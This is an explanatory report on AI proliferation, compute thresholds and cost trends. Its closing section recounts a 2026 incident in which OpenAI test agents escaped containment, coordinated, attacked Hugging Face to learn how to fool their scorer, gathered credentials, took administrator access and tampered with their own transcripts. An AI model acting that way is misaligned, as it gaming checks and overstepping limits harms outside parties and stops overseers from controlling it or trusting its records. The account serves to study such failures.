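# Which actors could build dangerous AI systems, and how hard access is to control

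## Who could build a dangerous AI system, and by what routes

AI proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run powerful AI systems from the few organisations that have it now to other firms, governments and small groups. Few organisations can train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, because the chips and expertise cost so much. Others can instead download such a model, imitate it, steal it or pay to use it. The route they take largely determines their costs and whether anyone can stop them afterwards.

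### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections whose strengths are called the model weights. Training sets these weights. The model attempts an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions of examples or more. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

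The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pre-training, the most compute-intensive stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of that cost, to improve it at some task or change how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot.

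The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, and outsiders use the model through a service that the developer controls and can switch off. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them.

Dangerous AI systems can do harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. In misalignment, a system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended.

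How dangerous is dangerous? Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm;
- it can substantially help people develop systems that cause such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm directly;
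- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such systems.

Under a narrower definition with only the first condition, a model would not be dangerous if it does excellent AI research but can do nothing terrible itself, or if it withholds help with pathogens only because its developer trained it to refuse. Barnett counts both kinds of model as dangerous. That seems right for open weights, because refusal is a learned behaviour that a new owner can try to train away. But Barnett sets no limit on how much effort a modification may take, and with enough further training almost any capable model could become harmful, so the definition covers too much. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development on its own, so a regulator could not yet apply his conditions as a test.

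### Three classes of actor and five routes

The actors fall roughly into large firms, states and small groups. Large firms own or lease the big data centres and employ the people who know how to use them, and they are easy to find. States can spend more, hide a programme inside a classified site and compel firms to cooperate. Small groups, from university laboratories and start-ups to criminal gangs and lone individuals, have little money, but there are many of them. These classes overlap, since a firm may work under state direction and a gang may rent a firm's hardware.

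Any of them could come by a dangerous system in one of five ways.

- Training from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, tens of thousands of chips and scarce specialists, and it is hard to keep secret because the site is so large.
- Downloading an open-weight model and modifying it takes little money, a few chips and ordinary machine-learning skill, and the developer need never know.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, takes a competent team, a moderate number of chips, money for the stronger model's outputs, and some concealment if that model's owner forbids the practice.
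- Theft takes no training budget and only enough chips to run the result, but it needs an insider or very able intruders, and it has to stay secret until the copy is out.
- Renting access to a closed model takes a fee, no chips and hardly any skill, though a malicious customer has to hide the purpose from a provider who can monitor requests and close the account.

The routes also differ in what they give the actor. Thieves and downloaders keep the weights permanently, while a renter gets answers only as long as the provider allows. A distiller also keeps weights, but those of a model that imitates the original. Making the imitation can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's reasoning for about $10,000. That sum excludes the cost of pre-training the fine-tuned model, so it applies to someone who already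 has a good model to start from, which an open-weight release can provide.

Large firms mostly train their own models, and other actors copy from them. Most small groups will download, rent or distil a model. States can take any route, including theft, to which their intelligence services are well suited.

Much AI regulation assumes that dangerous capability requires enormous hardware and so stays with a few visible companies. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, called this assumption "Big Compute". He expected it to be undermined by small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models, and by models that others improve after release. He wrote that under Big Compute, giving away a leading model without conditions would be financial suicide. Developers have nonetheless published the weights of very strong models. Barnett puts the size of the top open models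 at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Why training is easier to restrict than running

Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. To stop training, an inspector has to find a modest number of very large sites. The chips in them come from a highly concentrated supply chain, and Kembery, following earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, adds that outsiders can detect such hardware, count it and deny it to a buyer. An inspector trying to stop people from running an existing model would have to watch every small cluster that could hold it.

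Deleting the model does not solve the problem. Developers train on many machines at once and save intermediate versions as they go, so an ordinary training run leaves many copies. Even a government that destroyed them all could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained.

The contrast is less sharp than the chip counts suggest. A few chips can run a model, but they can't run thousands of copies or let one copy reason at length quickly. This limit matters more than it used to, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A gang with stolen weights can therefore do less with them than the firm it stole them from, and some harmful uses may need clusters large enough to monitor.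 Barnett accepts this possibility but worries about models that can do AI research, since their owners could rapidly improve methods through inference alone.

Training will also become less conspicuous because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. In the estimates Barnett collects, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the rate held steady, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips could be done in the same time on ten of the same chips after a little over six years at the low end of that range, or less than two at the high end. Cheaper training brings a given capability within reach of more actors (the access effect) and gives the richest developers more capability for the same money (the performance effect).

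### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that n actors each hold a dangerous system, that each has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. One actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, the probability is about 5% for 5 actors and about 87% for 200, even though each of the 200 is no more reckless than each of the 5. Each of the 200 would have to become forty times safer to bring the probability back down to 5%.

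Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(n × p) years, or 14 years for the five actors above and four months for the 200. He wrote that the mathematics applies to any such technology, not only biotechnology, and that machine intelligences could count among the actors. His p includes disasters from any cause, such as hatred, incompetence or bad design, so it covers accidents as well as attacks.

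The results depend on weak inputs. For n, Sotos counted the roughly 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses about the same number, assumes a one-in-a-million yearly probability for each person, and gets a median of 3.8 years. Nobody has measured that probability. The headcount is also high by Sotos's own rule, which includes only actors who can both make a weapon and deliver it. That rule is why he puts the nuclear figure at about two, although bomb designs are comparatively well known. Likewise, a person who has downloaded an AI model counts towards n only if they could carry out every step needed to cause a disaster.

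Real actors also differ in p. The formula then becomes one minus the product of each actor's chance of not causing a disaster, and one actor with a high p can account for most of the risk. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, 2,755 actors at one in a million each give a median of 251 years until disaster, and raising one of them to 15% cuts it to 4.2 years. If ten of the 200 actors in the earlier example carry a 20% risk each and the rest carry none, the average is still 1% and the yearly chance of disaster hardly changes, at 89%. But stopping those ten would now remove all the danger. A developer can exploit such differences by screening customers, but not if it publishes the model's weights.

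Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Actors who start from the same base model inherit its flaws, and firms that use the same training methods probably share blind spots. Suppose all 200 actors rely on one method, which is equally likely to be sound, so that p is zero for everyone, or flawed, so that p is 2%. Each actor's risk is still 1% on average, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 87% to 49%. The lower figure is not very reassuring, because if the method is flawed, the expected number of disasters in the year is four instead of two. Sotos argues that spreading p around its mean shortens a civilisation's expected survival, which holds when p differs between actors but not when one shared unknown changes p for all of them at once. Such dependence seems more likely for misalignment, where the fault lies in the shared model, than for misuse, where it lies in many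 separate people.

### The unilateralist's curse

None of this requires bad intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a case in which each of N agents can take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it serves the common good. None of them knows the step's true value, so each makes an estimate that contains a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, one sufficiently optimistic agent is enough for it to happen. The probability that at least one agent acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that a single agent makes an honest misjudgement. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent gets it wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least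 one acts is about 50%.

In 1859, Thomas Austin released a few European rabbits in Australia for sport, when many others could have done so and had not. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is a similar decision, because one developer can make it for everyone. If ten developers could publish such weights and nine think it unwise, the tenth can still go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. An agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The group might vote or defer to an existing law or institution, or each agent might demand stronger evidence. In one example, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, one of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1.

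*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse need not affect all agents, because those who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree about ideal reasoners but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation. AI developers who fear that a rival will get ahead of them have a further reason not to attempt it.

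*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects that history does not clearly favour conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. Even if such acts have turned out well on average, that is little reassurance about releases that nobody can reverse. The objection is a good one for whistleblowers inside AI companies, because they also act unilaterally and a strict norm of conformity would silence them.

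### Containing misuse and containing misalignment

To contain misuse, a developer has to keep a system's dangerous abilities away from certain people, usually through safeguards such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans, together with good security around the weights. Checks on customers don't help against misalignment, which can arise even in a firm with trustworthy staff and no customers. To contain a misaligned system, the developer has to limit the system itself by restricting which networks and tools it can reach, having its actions reviewed, and making sure staff can shut it down. Securing the weights helps with both problems, because it obstructs thieves and also a system that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

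Preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. If an AGI's aims differ from those of its makers, it may seek power, since power helps with almost any aim. If it reliably does what its operators want, it gives a would-be dictator a tool more powerful than any other. A person cannot carry out a plan through a system that ignores instructions, so catastrophic misuse requires a sufficiently aligned system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this.

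The severity of the conflict depends on who holds the weights. A developer can train a closed model to be helpful but refuse a poisoner, which reduces both dangers. A poisoner who has the weights can try to remove the refusals and keep the helpfulness. The argument is also weaker for crude harms than for elaborate ones, because someone who only wants to cause damage can tolerate a tool that obeys half the time.

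*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers can't count on solving alignment to make a race to AGI safe. Even a solution that every frontier developer adopted would remove only one of several independent risks. Another is misuse, which may be prevented for years and then happen when the technology, the institutions around it or the people with access change.

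## How many developers can train above legal compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York set one at 10^26. Counting the firms that have trained a model above these thresholds gives a rough estimate of how many actors can build powerful AI from scratch. The count may leave out others that are able to but have had no reason to try.

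### What the thresholds trigger

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, so the duties cover both misuse and misalignment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines.

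A lower tier begins at 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. Providers in that tier mainly have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law uses the same compute threshold. These laws don't limit how large a model anyone may train, although some treaty proposals would use compute thresholds to do so.

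*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that training compute is a practical basis for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check the figure afterwards, and the cost of large runs keeps universities and small firms out of scope. The article treats a threshold as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny, because compute is only loosely related to harm. It also points out that there is no agreed way to count compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model that outside analysts place a little below 10^25 operations may therefore legally exceed the Act's threshold.

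### Who is above them now

The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The list includes 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese firm Zhipu have two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco have one each.

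Some of these entries are uncertain. Epoch calculates training compute directly when a developer discloses the size of its model and dataset, or its chips and training time. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch names another 22 models that might be above the threshold.

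The list stops in mid-2025, but a later table from Epoch AI adds OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, bringing the total to at least 36 models and 13 developers. That is consistent with the EU's code of practice, whose drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office wrote to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026 about copyright and training data, but those duties also apply to lower-tier providers, so that figure doesn't count systemic-risk providers alone.

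Epoch's tables list three models above 10^26 FLOP, from two developers: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (about 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labels the Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 estimates speculative. It puts GPT-5 below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives no compute figures for the strongest closed models of 2026, so the number of developers that have crossed 10^26 is not publicly known.

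Capacity is easier to estimate. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (40% of its rated speed), a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days and costs around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP over the same period takes 29,000 chips and costs $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of five top developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI). All five could very likely train above 10^26 FLOP today.

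By the same calculation, many companies that have never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP could afford to. They would still have to find the specialists, and the rental cost doesn't include salaries, data, experiments or failed runs.

More actors have such a model than can train one, because Meta and Nvidia have published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 340B, which are both on Epoch's list.

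### What forecasters expected

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted that the number of models above the thresholds would grow quickly. Both used Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, state of the art, highly cited or expensive to train.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its median scenario that 10 models will exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In that scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. If investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster, the 2030 figure is 61. If a boom produces a trillion-dollar cluster, it is 528. The paper estimates the size of each year's largest run from projections of the biggest developer's hardware spending, the number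 of operations a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below that run in the pattern seen since 2010, samples from that distribution and counts the models above a given threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total supply of compute instead. They averaged two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4x from a detailed analysis and 6.3x from the historical record, giving the lower one three times the weight, and got about 4.1x. They assigned 40% of the supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that, and divided this training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. A smooth curve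 through Epoch's median figures for 2027 and 2030 gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The two forecasts share a database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Only three models are known to exceed 10^26, far fewer than the 30 that Epoch expected by the start of 2027 and fewer even than the 10 in its conservative scenario. Much of the shortfall is surely due to secrecy, since a model with no published estimate can't be counted. But some of it may be real. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about as much compute as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released half a year earlier. The largest run that Epoch knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If the record had kept growing at the 5x yearly rate that Epoch reports for frontier language models, it would now be close to 4 × 10^27. Developers have also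 been moving effort from pre-training to later stages of training, which these estimates capture badly. It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast, which runs to 2028.

Even if the forecasts of hundreds of models are right, the number of developers could be much smaller. The totals are cumulative, so they include every successor a firm releases and don't fall when a firm drops out. Epoch's list has almost three models per developer, and established firms will probably keep releasing more. Kumar and Manning's method also limits how many developers can train the largest models. If the largest run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning let the largest run's share vary between those values, though they expected the number of competing developers to grow.

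A fixed compute threshold also catches a growing number of models that are no longer close to the frontier. In Epoch's median scenario, developers release only 11 models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Kumar and Manning project a similarly stable 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. A regulator who wanted to watch only the most capable developers could define the threshold relative to the largest run, but this would exempt models that would have been alarming two years before.

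### Why the largest investors get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who can train what as costs fall. A developer invests i dollars in compute. The money buys a budget of b operations, with

b = f_h(i),

where f_h is hardware price performance, the operations that a dollar buys. Training turns this budget into a model of performance p, with

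p = f_a(b),

where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Putting one inside the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

Pilz and colleagues call f_c compute efficiency. Chips improve and so do methods, so f_c(i) rises over time for every i.

Progress lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance. This is the access effect. Progress also raises the performance that a given investment can achieve, and this performance effect benefits small developers as well as the richest. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A student could then afford what had needed a modest research budget, while someone with $1,000 could do far better than 93%.

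Suppose one firm can spend $1 billion on a training run and another can spend $10 million, and a dangerous capability first becomes achievable at $1 billion. If training methods become 3x more efficient each year and the price performance of AI chips doubles every two years, roughly the rate Pilz and colleagues give, the cost of reaching that capability falls 18-fold in two years. The small firm needs it to fall 100-fold, which takes about 3.2 years. By then, the large firm can do for $1 billion what would have cost $100 billion at the start, and it may have reached several further capabilities that the small firm can't yet afford.

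Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to develop dangerous capabilities first and others to gain them later. They distinguish performance, which is measured by things like prediction error and improves smoothly, from capabilities, the things a model can do in the world, which may appear abruptly. So it can be hard to predict how much compute a dangerous capability requires. But if it requires a lot, the developer with the most compute will probably find it first. They conclude that governments should oversee the biggest developers and use the time before others catch up to prepare.

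The argument assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. In practice, leading firms keep some of their methods secret and have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead. Other factors can shrink it. A task may have a performance ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy two decades ago and a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain. A leader that publishes its model's weights also removes the cost barrier for everyone. The argument also concerns general systems, where compute matters most. A specialised system trained on unusual data could become dangerous at a much smaller scale, so the biggest spender might not be the first to encounter the danger.

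### How fast the cost falls

The length of the head start depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates of that rate differ enormously, and they do not all measure the same thing.

Epoch AI's best estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance falls by about 3x a year, which is the lowest of the common figures. Pre-training performance is how well a model predicts text before any further training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research with a similar result, that better methods have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5x a year.

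Estimates of about 6x a year are based on benchmark scores, which measure what a finished model can do, so they include improvements in fine-tuning and other work after pre-training. Epoch also expects a rate above 3x a year when these improvements are included.

The highest figures in Barnett's range, 16x to 60x a year, measure catch-up by comparing the first model to reach a given score with the later models that match it using the least compute. Epoch's own data show how such large figures arise. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost seven times less compute after eight and a half months, or about 15x a year.

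But the result depends heavily on which two models are compared. Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 beat it a month later with an eighth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI used more compute than that score required, not because methods improved eightfold in a month. The first developer to reach a score often uses more compute than necessary, so comparing it with the later developer that used the least overstates how fast methods improve. A later developer may also have used distillation, in which case its total omits the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from.

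If a capability costs $100 million in training compute today, dividing that by the yearly rate gives its cost a year later, assuming chip prices stay constant.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 16x | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 60x | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

At 3x, a well-funded start-up could reach the capability in two years. At 60x, a person with a good salary could also do so in that time, and the head start in the earlier example would shrink from 3.2 years to about one.

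The bottom figure should not be taken at face value. Two years of 60x progress means a 3,600-fold saving, and a trend fitted over a short period can stop well before that. The sum would cover compute alone, with no money for data or for engineers who know the new methods. For an actor who cannot imitate a stronger model, 3x to 6x seems the safer assumption. Someone who can copy from the leaders may do much better. (Epoch also reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9x and 900x a year, which is a different quantity and says little about who can train one.)

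All these rates also rest on the assumption that everyone benefits equally from progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which sorts well-known inventions into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They measure compute-equivalent gain, the compute that the old method needs divided by the compute that the new one needs for equal performance. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23. But earlier research had found that older designs were more efficient than transformers in small models. The large-scale group also includes mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Sanderson and colleagues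 estimate its gain at about 7, which developers get mostly in runs above 10^23 FLOP.

They then trained small language models of two sizes with various methods switched on or off. The methods that should help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The large-scale methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. This fits their classification but does not prove it, because no model in the experiment was big enough for the large-scale methods to show a net benefit.

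If the finding is right, very small developers benefit more slowly from the access effect. But a run of 10^23 FLOP already counts as "large scale", and it is a hundred times smaller than the EU threshold and costs about $140,000 on the rental assumptions above. The slower gains would therefore apply to hobbyists and most academics, while medium-sized companies could still benefit as the leaders do. For example, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below 10^25 FLOP, so a model on a par with the best of mid-2025 may escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

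### Will small developers converge on the leaders?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that the leaders' advantage will fade because compute has diminishing returns. A language model's prediction error has one part that no amount of training can remove and another that shrinks as a power of compute. As everyone's compute grows, the second part approaches zero for rich and poor developers alike, so the difference between their models' errors shrinks too.

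This can happen even if richer developers keep increasing their lead in spending. For example, suppose the removable error falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is compute adjusted for better methods. If a small developer has an error of 1, a large developer with 1,000 times as much compute has an error of 0.35, a difference of 0.65. Over four years, with progress at the 18-fold rate used above, the small developer's error falls to 0.42 on a constant budget. If the large developer also triples its spending every year, it ends with 81,000 times as much compute as the small one and an error of 0.08. The difference is then 0.34, about half of what it was, although the ratio of their spending has grown 81-fold.

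The mathematics of the convergence argument is sound, but it concerns prediction error, and a small difference in error can matter a great deal in use. If one system fails at 1% of steps and another at 0.5%, and any failure ruins the task, they complete a 100-step task 37% and 61% of the time. For a 500-step task, the rates are 0.7% and 8%. Competition can also magnify a small advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that the best trading system may take most of the profit even if it is only slightly better than the second best. The argument also assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of text prediction. Much recent progress comes from other kinds of training, for which the old curves may not hold.

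The leading companies are spending as if they still expect returns from more compute. Epoch reports that investment in the largest training cluster has grown about threefold a year, and in May 2025 it put the clusters then under construction at around $10 billion. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Epoch thinks cheaper training encourages this spending because better methods increase the return on a very large run. It notes that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving. Epoch also says the pattern could break. Spending on ordinary computers grew as they got cheaper, but its share of the economy began to fall around 2000, when most buyers had what they needed.

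So far the scores show no convergence. In summer 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B stood about 5 points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, stood about 7 points below GPT-5.5. The margins of error are several points wide, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it halved. The index may also be a poor test of convergence, because Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks as developers master the old ones.

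If a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, small developers will reach that level even if the leaders are far ahead by then. Convergence therefore matters less to the number of actors who can do serious harm than it might seem. The leaders' advantage does affect defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer with a much stronger model can find and repair software flaws before weaker models find them. They doubt that this works in biology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model would not protect anyone.

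## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: misaligned systems inside large firms

The performance effect suggests that the richest developers will encounter a dangerous capability first. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a long task without a person directing each step. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack counts as misalignment, although human decisions made it possible.

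### How the intrusion unfolded

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but containment failed, and some of them reached both one another and the outside world.

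Two people from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

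Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That alarm was about OpenAI's own systems, where the agents had gone next and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's staff connected the two events on 20 July and announced the connection publicly the next day.

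California, which sued OpenAI in November, says the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring. Both accounts may be partly right. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated internally, then asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

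In late May, more than a month before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not learn of this. Those who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the behaviour meant, and the company resumed testing within days. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, has since traced probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the event of that date, but researchers who reviewed the evidence think the activity went further than OpenAI described.

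### Why the agents attacked

According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), one security researcher compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. ExploitGym unintentionally included tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

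OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway. One held back until another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that the group might find useful. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that power helps with almost any aim. But METR's investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents were extraordinarily persistent in pursuing a passing grade, and nothing in the records suggests a grand plan.

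These findings come from a limited investigation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, although METR saw only small trials of this. OpenAI limited the scope to events up to 13 July, excluded the quality of its safeguards and its response, and could redact any non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The finding on motive seems fairly solid, because hundreds of agents wrote quite openly about cheating.

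The deeper cause is less certain. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. METR has since argued for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

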